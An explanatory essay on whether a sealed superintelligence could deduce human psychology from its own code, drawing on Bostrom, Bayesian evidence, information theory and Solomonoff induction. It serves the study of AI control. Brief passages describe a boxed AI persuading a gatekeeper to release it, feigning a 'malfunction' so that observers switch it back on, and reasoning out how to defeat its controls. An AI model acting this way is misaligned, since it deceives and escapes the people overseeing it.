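# Could a superintelligence work out human psychology from its own source code?

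## The question and where it came from

A superintelligence is a reasoner that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Philosophers and AI researchers have wondered what one could find out if it were shut away from the world. In one extreme thought experiment, engineers build a superintelligence, seal it off, and give it only an archived copy of its own program to read. Could it work out from the program what the people who wrote it are like?

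The question comes from AI safety research, where it bears on a practical proposal to keep a dangerous system ignorant of human beings. The answer depends mostly on ideas from older fields, chiefly probability theory and the theory of computation. Some writers suspect that a sufficiently intelligent mind could infer a great deal from very little data, while others think that no amount of intelligence makes up for missing data.

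### What the AI has, and what would count as success

The AI in the thought experiment (the isolated AI, from here on) can read its own archived code and receives nothing else from outside. It has no camera, network connection or library, and nobody types questions to it. The thought experiment depends on that last condition, because even one typed sentence would show the AI some grammar, some vocabulary and some hint of what the person typing wanted.

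Source code is the program text that people write in a programming language, such as an instruction to switch on a fan when the temperature passes 30 degrees. Such text makes up only a small part of today's AI systems. Most of their ability lies in their weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets and that hold what the network has learned. In a network that filters email, one weight might be 0.83, and it might govern how strongly the word "prize" pushes a message towards the spam folder. A training procedure, not an engineer, arrived at that number by nudging it up and down over a great many sample messages.

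A network trained on billions of pages of human writing already contains a great deal of information about human psychology, so if it described its makers well, that would be almost no evidence that it could infer their psychology from code. To test that inference alone, the thought experiment has to assume that the isolated AI got its ability some other way, such as from algorithms that people designed by hand or from long practice on mathematics and artificial worlds.

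Besides its code, the isolated AI has logic and mathematics, which need no data. It also knows that it exists and can reason, and it has as much computing time as one cares to grant. But it cannot run experiments. After a wrong guess, it can only reread the same code, whereas a human scientist studying an animal could observe the animal again.

The isolated AI succeeds if what it read or deduced leads it to give the true account of its makers a high probability and the rival accounts a low one. Producing the true account isn't enough, since a fast enough computer could print every possible description of a species without having learned anything. Suppose the engineers outside ask whether the makers sleep, whether they grieve for their dead, and whether they lie to one another and about what. The AI should commit itself on such questions, because answering "50 percent" to everything would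 be honest but useless, and it should be right about as often as its stated probabilities imply.

Even so, "an account of the makers" could mean several quite different achievements, and it is easy to slide from one to another in the middle of an argument. It helps to separate three grades of knowledge:

- Knowledge of makers: somebody built the system, and whoever it was had limits, such as a finite memory or a tendency to make mistakes.
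- Knowledge of the species: facts typical of human beings, including their emotions, their biases and their social motives.
- Knowledge of particulars: facts about this programmer, this company or this culture.

The grades differ in kind, and they are not always in order of difficulty. If a programmer signs a file, an AI can easily learn a particular fact from the signature (a string of letters that apparently names someone) but almost nothing about what frightens people or makes them jealous. Reaching one grade also doesn't guarantee reaching the next. An AI that finds a corrected error in its code has good reason to think that its makers err and notice their errors. That doesn't establish whether they feel embarrassed about it, which is the sort of thing "human psychology" usually means.

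### A forum exchange in 2010

The worry about source code appears in a February 2010 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. One contributor described giving up on the idea of a "human-blind" AI, which would be kept in a very simple world with no resemblance to ours so that it would never learn about people. The contributor had realised that the system could still read its own code, and that any AI would be a huge program containing a lot of potential information about how clever its authors were and how they thought.

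The contributor admitted to having no idea how an AI would use this information, but could not rule out that it would, and could not see how to keep the information away from it. Anyone who did know how, the contributor added, should use the same skill to make the AI friendly in the first place. Even without the code, the contributor argued, the AI could observe and think about its own behaviour. If humans were really smart, they could "wake up alone in a room and infer how we evolved".

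Someone replied by questioning both halves of this idea. They asked whether an AI could certainly read its own source code, since that seemed to them like assuming that a sufficiently intelligent brain in a vat could work out its own anatomy by introspection alone. They also asked whether "superintelligent" now just meant able to extrapolate nearly anything from a very narrow range of data.

A mind does not automatically have a view of the machinery it runs on, and the brain-in-a-vat objection is sound on this point. People think with neurons, but for most of history they did not know it; Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. A program likewise has no automatic view of its own source code. But the thought experiment gives the isolated AI a readable copy, which is more like giving the brain in the vat its complete wiring diagram, so the objection does not apply to the version of the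 question considered here.

The objection about narrow data still stands. It also shows how little the first contributor had claimed. "I can't rule it out" is a sensible attitude for someone designing a safeguard, where the burden of proof lies on whoever says the thing is safe. But it is very weak evidence that the inference is possible. Someone would still have to say which features of a program indicate which features of a mind.

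### Bostrom's two routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same worry in *Superintelligence* (2014) while surveying ways to control an AI more capable than its builders. Some of these methods limit what the system can do. One of them, which Bostrom calls "stunting", limits the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. An AI that is stunted too little may find a way to make itself smarter and escape control, but one that is stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software".

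Bostrom argues that restricting a superintelligence's data would not guarantee that it is harmless. One could build it without sensors and load its memory only with facts about peptide chemistry. It would be brilliant about peptides and, one would hope, harmless in every other domain. Bostrom develops his argument by taking away more and more of the data.

The question starts with what it means for information to be "about" a topic. Any fact can in principle bear on any other topic, depending on what else the reasoner knows. A database on peptides, for example, also carries traces of how it came to exist. A shrewd reader could use what it includes and leaves out to infer something about the state of human science, the instruments chemists use and how they are made, and eventually the brains and societies of the people who thought the studies worth doing.

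Bostrom then removes the database too. Even with no designated body of knowledge, he writes, a sufficiently superior mind might learn much by introspection, from "the design choices reflected in its source code, the physical characteristics of its circuitry". An endnote gives examples of the physical characteristics: the capacity of the data buses (the channels that carry data between parts of a computer), the time it takes to reach different parts of memory, and how often a stored bit flips at random. Design choices fit the strict thought experiment, in which the archived code is all there is to read, but these physical measurements go a little beyond it.

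The other route does not even require the source code. According to the passage, a superintelligence could perhaps deduce a good deal about the world a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. It would start from logic, a bias towards simpler possible worlds, and a few elementary facts that follow from its own existence as a reasoning system. It might then imagine different laws of physics and work out what planets would form under each, what intelligent life would evolve, and what societies that life would develop. Finally, it might work out what methods those societies would use to try to control an AI, and how an AI could defeat them.

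Bostrom lists introspection and a priori reasoning as separate possibilities. A superintelligence using introspection would start from its own code, which its makers wrote, and infer what they were like. If it reasoned from physics instead, it would start without any trace of them and work out every kind of maker there might have been. It could also combine the two, using physics to list candidate makers and the code to rule some out. Either method could fail independently of the other, because the code may contain too little information about its makers, or physics may allow too many kinds of maker.

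The passage qualifies its claims with "might" and "perhaps". The preface to *Superintelligence* says such qualifiers are deliberate and warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong. The passage gives no worked example, no sample of code from which a reader could infer a human trait such as vanity, and no estimate of how much code would be needed. It does conclude that nobody should count on a lack of information as the chief restraint on a superintelligence. That advice requires only a real possibility that the AI could make such inferences, so one can accept it and still doubt that an isolated AI would get beyond knowledge of its makers.

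Later summaries have tended to leave out the source code, which is a pity, because it is the part of the argument that one could most easily check against real programs. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, reduces the passage to the remark that a strong AI may infer much from little apparent access to information. It lists "That Alien Message", a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as related fiction. A chapter summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies keeps the a priori deduction and the facts implied by the peptide data, but omits the source code.

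### Why the answer matters

Suppose the engineers let their sealed AI exchange text with one human gatekeeper. Bostrom reports an informal experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person played the AI and had two hours to persuade another person, over a text link, to let it out. The player succeeded in three of five trials, each with a different gatekeeper. The player had the large advantage of a lifetime of being human and dealing with humans. A real AI that knew nothing about people would lack this advantage and would have to learn what persuades a gatekeeper during the conversation, which is why keeping it ignorant is attractive. But if it can work out human psychology from its own code before the conversation starts, the safeguard is weak, and the engineers may not notice.

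Cutting the text link does not entirely remove the problem. Bostrom points out that a system stops being isolated as soon as anyone observes it, because its power consumption, its memory use and the traces that remain after shutdown all carry information out. An AI that expected observers could choose to "malfunction" in whichever way would make them most likely to switch it on again. To choose well, though, it needs some idea of who is watching. Knowledge of makers might tell it that somebody will probably investigate a fault. To pick a fault that would arouse pity, or greed, it would need knowledge of the species. (The philosopher David Chalmers has considered a related safeguard, sealed virtual worlds.)

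But if the inference fails, ignorance of people is a real obstacle for a sealed system, and engineers could make some use of that ignorance if they can actually keep human data out.

### Terms for weighing evidence

Arguments on this subject are often about whether a small piece of code gives an AI any information. The usual way to measure how much it gives is Bayesian probability, which treats learning as the adjustment of odds.

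A hypothesis is a possible account of the world or part of it, such as "The makers have ten fingers." A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing a given piece of evidence. Suppose the isolated AI starts by giving the ten-finger hypothesis odds of 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 percent, and spreads the rest over other numbers of fingers, including zero.

It now reads its code and finds it full of round decimal numbers. A timer waits 1,000 milliseconds; a list holds 100 entries. (A figure like 1,024 would be less help, since it is a power of two and probably reflects the binary hardware.) Suppose that ten-fingered makers would write such code 80 percent of the time, and all other makers 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and here it is 80 divided by 10, or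 8. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/16 × 8 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 equal a probability of one third. The AI has learned something, but it should still consider ten fingers less likely than not.

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. A finding supplies one bit if it is twice as probable when the makers have ten fingers as when they do not. The decimal numbers multiplied the odds by 8, which is three doublings, so they supplied three bits. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Starting from odds of 1 to 16, the AI needs four bits to reach even odds and about fourteen to reach a thousand to one in favour.

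The arithmetic is easy, but the 80 percent and 10 percent estimates are hard to obtain. A human reader finds them roughly believable because humans have hands and have learned that many cultures count in tens. The isolated AI has no experience of hands or cultures, so it has to work out from general principles how a creature's body would shape its way of counting, and how its way of counting would shape its programs. If it cannot do that, and has to treat decimal numbers as equally probable whatever the makers' hands are like, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the code provides zero bits of evidence about fingers.

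## How much evidence an inference needs

Whether the makers have ten fingers is one small question among the many that an account of their whole species has to answer, and each answer requires a certain number of bits of evidence. A fast reasoner needs as many bits as a slow one, because the formulas don't include running time.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

In its usual form, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a reasoner has seen some evidence E:

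P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Here P(E|H) means the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The awkward term is P(E), the probability of seeing that evidence at all, because working it out means averaging over every hypothesis there is. But write the same line for a rival hypothesis R, divide one line by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|R)]

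The rule from the ten-finger example lets a reasoner compare two accounts of its makers without first listing all the others. If several findings are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply and their bits of evidence add.

Codebreakers used this formula in the Second World War. Alan Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition, 2015) gives an example with three messages in an unfamiliar cipher, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. Turing guessed that the prior probability of a cipher rule requiring this was about 1 in 5 million. Without a rule, the chance of that pair appearing in that place is 1 in 676 (26 × 26) for one message and about 1 in 309 million for all three. Dividing 309 million by 5 million gives odds of roughly 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. In bits, the messages supply 28 and offsetting the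 low prior takes 22, which leaves 6 in favour of the rule.

Turing then admitted that the argument was partly fallacious, because it considered only two explanations, a permanent rule and pure chance. The pair might instead be fixed for that day only, or it might stand for a common pair such as TH. A codebreaker always had to remember "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested". This is a serious difficulty for the isolated AI, which has to think of the true account of its makers before it can count any evidence for it.

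### Singling out one possibility among many

Suppose that N hypotheses are equally likely and exactly one is true. The true one starts at odds of 1 to N − 1 against the rest combined. Bringing it to even odds takes evidence that multiplies its odds by N − 1, which is log2(N − 1) bits, or about log2 N when N is large. Counting candidates gives the same figure. If each yes-or-no answer rules out half the remaining candidates, ten answers leave about a thousandth of the original N, and log2 N answers leave one.

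About 33 bits are enough to identify one person among 8 billion, because log2 of 8 billion is 32.9. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has calculated how much information everyday facts provide, using the 2007 world population of 6.6 billion. A birthday of 2 January provides 8.5 bits, and living in a particular postal district of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents, provides 23.8. Together these make 32.3 bits, which might leave a couple of people. Knowing the person's sex adds one more bit and is probably enough to identify them. Facts that overlap add less. A stranger's star sign provides 3.6 bits, but none if their birthday is already known.

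Reliable facts like these eliminate people for good. Evidence is usually noisier, and then log2 N bits give only an even chance of identifying the right person. Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take*, imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losers. Each beep provides two bits of evidence. Evidence of 131 million to 1 still lets through one losing ticket on average, which leaves the player with two tickets to choose from. With 28 bits the odds are 2 to 1, and it takes 34 to be 99 percent sure. By the same calculation, being 99 percent sure of identifying one person among 8 billion from noisy evidence would take about 40 bits.

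A good prior reduces the evidence needed. A hypothesis with prior probability p needs log2((1 − p)/p) bits to reach even odds. A detective who is sure that the thief is one of 500 employees needs only 9 bits instead of 33. The other 24 came from whatever made the detective sure. If the detective was wrong and had given outsiders one chance in a billion, it would take about 30 bits just to make an outsider as likely as an employee. If the detective had given outsiders a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence would be enough.

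The figure of 33 bits also depends on the reasoner already having a list of people to choose from, and the isolated AI has no such list of species. If an account of its makers had to answer 100 independent yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^100 possible accounts, and singling one out would take 100 bits. In a real species the answers are correlated (animals that nurse their young probably also recognise them), which reduces the number of bits needed, but only if the AI knows about the correlations.

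### Why rereading the file adds nothing

A likelihood ratio describes one finding. To ask how much a whole file could reveal, whatever happens to be in it, one needs an average, and information theory supplies one. The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), is the average number of bits it takes to settle X. H(X|Y) is the average number still needed once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it:

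I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. Suppose that half of all possible makers sleep, and that 90 percent of the sleepers and 10 percent of the others put a nightly shutdown routine in their programs. Before reading its program, the AI has one bit of uncertainty about whether its makers sleep. Checking for the routine reduces this to 0.47 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

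Now let X be some fact about the makers, Y the file they wrote, and Z the notes that the AI has made after studying the file for a second or for a billion years. X affects Y, and the AI computes Z from Y alone. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. The information that the file and the notes jointly carry about the makers can be split up in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

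The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information about X that the notes would add for someone who already has the file. It is zero because the notes depend only on the file and on any random choices the AI makes while it thinks, which have no connection with the makers. I(X;Y) therefore equals I(X;Z) plus a term that cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Suppose two species would have written exactly the same file, but only one of them grieves for its dead. An AI that reads the file will reason the same way whichever species wrote it. However long and well it reasons, it will reach the same conclusion about grief, and that conclusion will be wrong for one of the species.

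Y has to include everything through which the makers could have left a trace. If they shaped the AI's habits of thought, or if the hardware has quirks that the AI can detect, those belong in Y along with the file. Logic and mathematics don't, because they are the same whoever built the machine. Mutual information is an average over all the makers the AI might have had. The inequality therefore rules out any method of thinking that does better than Y allows across those makers, though a lucky guess in a single case is still possible.

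Computing can still uncover what is in the file. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in a cipher whose public key is known. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text already contains all the information in the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader without that power gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues therefore measure usable information relative to what a reader can compute, and by that measure computing does create information. They present this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. The milder reading in *Data Checklist* (2024) seems better. On that reading, processing makes existing information easier to use but creates none, so the inequality stands.

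AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, looks like a harder case. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues against concluding from classical information theory that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper is right about chess, where the rules determine the answer to every question about good play and the difficulty is in computing it. But AlphaZero could have played for ever without discovering that English speakers call one of the pieces a bishop, because the rules would be the same if they called it something else.

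### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

Mutual information needs probabilities for all the files that the makers might have written, but Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single file. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) contrasts two strings of 64 digits. One has the short description "32 repetitions of '01'", while the other is irregular and presumably has no description shorter than itself. A million binary digits of pi also look irregular, but their complexity is low because a short program prints them.

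Kolmogorov complexity, K, obeys a rule similar to the data-processing inequality. If f is a computation and c is a fixed constant, then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, because one way to print the output is to print the input and then run f on it. A short program run on a simple file can therefore produce a very large output, but the shortest description of the whole output will still be short.

No program can calculate K for every string. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), an entry in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, gives a proof. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program, V, which goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than V's own length. But V prints that string, so the string's complexity is at most V's length, which is a contradiction.

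Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and predicts the next symbol with a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. Like K, it is uncomputable, but it serves as an ideal standard for judging real reasoners.

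Its main attraction is a bound on its mistakes. Let μ be the process that really generates a sequence of binary digits, and at each step compare the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next digit with the probability under μ. Square the difference and add up the squares over the whole sequence, however long it is. According to Hutter, Legg and Vitányi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, the expected total satisfies:

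total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. It measures how complicated the source is, including whatever laws and starting conditions it takes to specify it. (Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a figure twice as large because they add the errors on both digits, and they allow for a small constant.)

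If a source has a K(μ) of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. Each step where the prediction is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to that total, so we should expect at most about 1,400 such steps, even in a sequence of trillions. Bounds like this give some support to the suspicion that an ideal mind could learn a lot from very little data.

But the bound applies to predictions of the next digit in the sequence. Suppose that makers who hum while they work and makers who work in silence would write identical programs. Solomonoff induction could satisfy the bound, and even predict every remaining digit perfectly, without changing its odds on humming, because each digit would be equally probable under both hypotheses. The isolated AI's file is also finite, so there are no predictions for the bound to cover after the last digit.

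A real AI can only approximate the ideal predictor, and the approximation can add a lot of error. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers predictors whose average loss, across all sources weighted by their priors, exceeds the ideal by at most a small amount η, measured in bits. The extra prediction error, averaged the same way, is also small, of order η. For a particular source μ with complexity K(μ), however, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^K(μ), up to a constant factor. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K(μ) is only 33 bits, η × 2^K(μ) is more than 8 million. This is a worst case, and the error is far smaller for typical sources. But the guarantee is weak for complicated sources, and a species with a long and accidental evolutionary history is complicated to specify.

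### A bound for a finite list of hypotheses

Learning theory has a more down-to-earth guarantee. Suppose that a learner has a finite class H of hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and sees m examples with correct answers, drawn independently from some source. It picks any hypothesis that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases from the same source, provided that:

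m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

To see why, take a bad hypothesis, one that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

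With 8 billion hypotheses, an error rate of 10 percent and 99 percent confidence, the sum is 10 × (22.8 + 4.6), so 275 examples are enough. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to 64 billion billion, raises the requirement only to 503. As with the 33 bits, the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so a modest amount of the right data can narrow down a very large set of them. In Solomonoff's bound, K(μ), the number of bits needed to specify the truth, plays a similar role.

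To learn about human beings in this way, however, the AI would need 275 questions about them together with the correct answers, and the questions it faced later would have to come from the same source. The isolated AI has no such examples, only a file that people wrote, which is at best indirect evidence about them.

### How much a megabyte can hold

A one-megabyte program contains 8 million bits, so it can carry at most 8 million bits of information about anything. That is about 240,000 times the 33 bits needed to identify one person among 8 billion. If only one bit in every 100,000 bore on the makers' psychology, the AI would have 80 relevant bits, enough in principle to answer 80 independent yes-or-no questions.

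But a megabyte of recorded coin flips has the same ceiling, and it carries no information at all about the temperament of whoever flipped the coins. Real program text lies somewhere in between. Much of it does a job that any competent maker would have to do in much the same way, such as sorting a list or taking a square root. Such code supplies next to no bits about jealousy, whether it runs to ten lines or ten thousand. (Which features of real code do better than this is a question about actual programs.)

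A longer file helps less than its length suggests, because the extra material can repeat evidence the AI already has. Round decimal numbers, for example, suggest that the programmers have ten fingers, but after the first thousand such numbers, another thousand hardly change the AI's estimate. Other information, such as a programmer's signature, is of little use without a directory to look it up in. The inference is therefore limited by how much relevant information the file contains, and file size is a poor measure of that.

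### Where the prior comes from

Every calculation so far began with a prior or a list of hypotheses. No-free-lunch theorems show that the data cannot supply this starting point. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove one with a simple counting argument.

In their example, an unknown function takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. Sixteen inputs remain unseen, so 19^16 functions, about 288 billion billion, fit the data. One nineteenth of these send 0 to 0, one nineteenth send it to 1, and so on. A learner that started by treating all functions as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about where 0 goes from the three observations.

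Almost anyone would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged. But in arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at 19, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the data equally well, and it sends 0 to 9. The finite-class bound doesn't help choose between them, because it depends only on how many members a class has. The first function belongs to a class of 361 straight-line formulas, and the second belongs to an equally small class of cubic formulas.

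Past experience can't break the tie by itself either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures that each embody one function and survive each day only if they give the right answer. If the original population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. The same argument applies to a learner that uses old problems to work out which kinds of function to expect in new ones. An AI with long practice on artificial worlds can apply its habits to the question of who made it, but only if it assumes that its makers resemble those worlds in some way.

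Induction can still work, but a learner needs some prior assumption about the world before it can start. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) includes a compact version of the theorem for yes-or-no questions, in which every learning method has an average error of one half over all possible worlds, each weighted equally. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that critics have often objected that real data are nothing like this uniform mixture. The critics are surely right, and people and machines do learn, but the belief that the world differs from the uniform mixture is itself a prior.

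Solomonoff's answer is to favour short programs, but K(x) depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. One universal computer can imitate another with the help of a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for very long sequences, but it may matter a great deal for a single file or species. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the difference between two machines' values for a given sequence "can be literally anything". It would be legitimate to design a reference machine with a built-in description of human nature that a one-bit instruction could print in full. Human beings would be among the simplest things on that machine, and a reasoner that used it would suspect human makers almost from the start. A different machine could give the same advantage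 to beings unlike any that ever lived.

So a preference for simplicity is a substantive assumption, and the choice of language is part of it, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also argues. Sterkenburg also doubts that a universal predictor is possible. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The isolated AI is a program, so it would never learn some computable patterns.

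Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of simplicity and propose a relative one. Under their proposal, a reasoner should prefer hypotheses it can describe briefly using everything it already has, which they call its information vantage point. For an AI, this includes its own code. They prove that a rival predictor can do substantially better only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data, and that no short program can create such information from nothing.

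By this standard, a human reader has a much richer vantage point than the isolated AI. The human can describe a hypothesis such as "the programmer was tired and wanted to go home" in a few words, because tiredness and homes are already familiar. The AI would have to build both ideas up from mathematics, which would take many bits, so it would give the hypothesis a tiny prior. Its engineers could compensate by building in a prior that favours creatures like themselves, but then they would have given the AI part of its knowledge of people.

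## What computing power can supply without new data

The isolated AI has plenty of time to think, but thinking helps with only some questions. The AI can work out whether 2^127 − 1 is prime without being told, because the answer follows from arithmetic and is the same in every possible world. It can't work out the same way whether its makers had ten fingers, because arithmetic is compatible with any number of fingers.

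With enough thinking, an AI could in principle answer a question without new data if the answer must be the same in any two worlds where it holds the same file, the same logic and the same habits of thought. The answer then follows from what the AI already holds. If the answer could differ between two such worlds, it depends on which one is actual, and thinking can only give odds (the data-processing inequality expresses the same limit). Many questions about people mix the two kinds. Whether a species with helpless young would tend to form lasting pairs might follow from a general theory of evolution, which an AI could perhaps work out for itself, but whether the AI's makers had helpless young does not follow from such a theory.

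### Games and theorems

AlphaZero shows how far a machine can get on questions whose answers follow from what it knows at the start. In 2017, DeepMind had the program learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game. Each network began by playing almost at random against itself. It estimated who would win from any position and which moves were worth considering, and a search procedure used these estimates to look ahead. The results of finished games then corrected the network, which improved the next search. AlphaZero was beating the strongest earlier programs within hours in chess and within days in Go.

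The isolated AI could train itself in mathematics in much the same way, because it can check whether a proof is valid. It can't learn human psychology this way, because it has no set of rules that generates human behavior. Even in chess, self-play gave AlphaZero no reason to learn which mistakes a nervous beginner makes.

In November 2026 AI systems answered a much deeper question that could be settled by deduction. For a square table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both are built from n! products (n! means n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), one for each way of choosing an entry from every row and every column. The determinant subtracts half of the products, while the permanent adds them all. The minus signs make possible a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in roughly n^3 steps.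 In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n. The conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both expressions eventually outgrow every fixed power of n, but they are far smaller than 2^n, roughly the number of operations the best known method takes. Both proofs come in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

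Settling the conjecture required no observations. The definitions of addition and multiplication already determined the answer, but mathematicians had failed to find it for more than forty years. The AI systems had, however, learned from human mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of the mathematician Volker Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum", then handles one of them by diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". The proofs are good evidence that reasoning can go well beyond what people had already deduced, but weaker evidence about how far a system could get from axioms alone, without human ideas to start from.

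Some answers also remain unfound even though they could be deduced without new data. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, but *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) points out that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was working on.

### Why a sealed mind can still get better at mathematics

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, sets out and rejects an argument that a sealed system can never become much cleverer than it was at the start. The argument begins with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern. Suppose that a closed computer runs an artificial evolution with 10^44 organisms and prints out the winner. However intricate the winner looks, the short program that specifies the tournament is enough to produce it. A closed system therefore cannot raise its own complexity, except by the bits needed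 to record how long it has been running, which number only about 40 for any moment in the first trillion steps. A few million random changes made from outside would raise the complexity a lot, because a full description would then have to list them.

The argument continues with the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all programs. If one can do it for every program up to a certain size, that size can't be much greater than the solver's own complexity. So handling larger programs seems to require more complexity, which has to come from outside, and the sealed mind can't get it.

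Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that the conclusion follows. He argues that real programs are far below the theoretical limit on solving the halting problem, so raising that limit doesn't help them. He would be astonished by a 500-state machine that could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Adding random bits to a mind raises its complexity as fast as anything can, but gives it no mathematical knowledge.

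With unlimited memory, the sealed mind could find any proof it might otherwise read in the outside world. It could write out every sensory experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its own reactions, and reading the proof would be one of those experiences. Observation could teach it more mathematics only if it saw something like a light in the sky that flashed correct answers to the halting problem. Even then, the mind would have to trust the light from the beginning, because it couldn't check the answers.

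Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. Life evolves in it, and civilisations spread between galaxies and do mathematics for trillions of years. By Kolmogorov's measure, all of this contains only 400 bits of information, far fewer than the programmer's brain, yet it could solve very hard mathematical problems. It would still have limits. For example, Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to work out the longest time that a 100-state program can run before it stops.

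For mathematics, this reply seems right if the mind has the enormous memory and time the reply assumes. AlphaZero is a modest real example. Changing a few digits in its code can make it train for tens of millions of games instead of one, and only the longer training produces a program that can beat a grandmaster.

### A universe can be simpler than a planet

By Kolmogorov's measure, the set of all possible books of up to two million characters is simpler than *Middlemarch*, which is one of the books in it. A program that prints every book in the set is only a few lines long, while a program that prints only *Middlemarch* has to contain the novel in some compressed form.

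Yudkowsky applies this to physics. Suppose that the laws of nature fit into 500 bits (a figure chosen for illustration), and that a program runs them forward to produce everything there is: every galaxy and, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, every alternative history. The program is still only about 500 bits long. To print the Earth alone, it also needs directions for finding the Earth:

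K(Earth) ≤ K(universe) + bits needed to find the Earth in it

The second term is location information, the bits needed to pick out our Earth. With 10^22 planets and a single history, Earth's number on a list of planets would be enough, which takes about 73 bits. But quantum histories branch all the time, and Yudkowsky estimates that picking out our Earth from all its variants takes about as many bits as listing the positions of its atoms. If only one history is real, the description still needs those bits to record how each chance event turned out.

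Yudkowsky concedes that looking at the stars is "good for figuring out where in the universe you are", though not much good for learning mathematics. This is a very large concession for an isolated AI, because the same laws of physics presumably allow a great many intelligent species, and learning about its makers is largely a matter of working out which species wrote its source code. Even if the AI had simulated an entire universe, it would have equally good accounts of humans and every other species, and only the source code could help it tell which of them were its makers.

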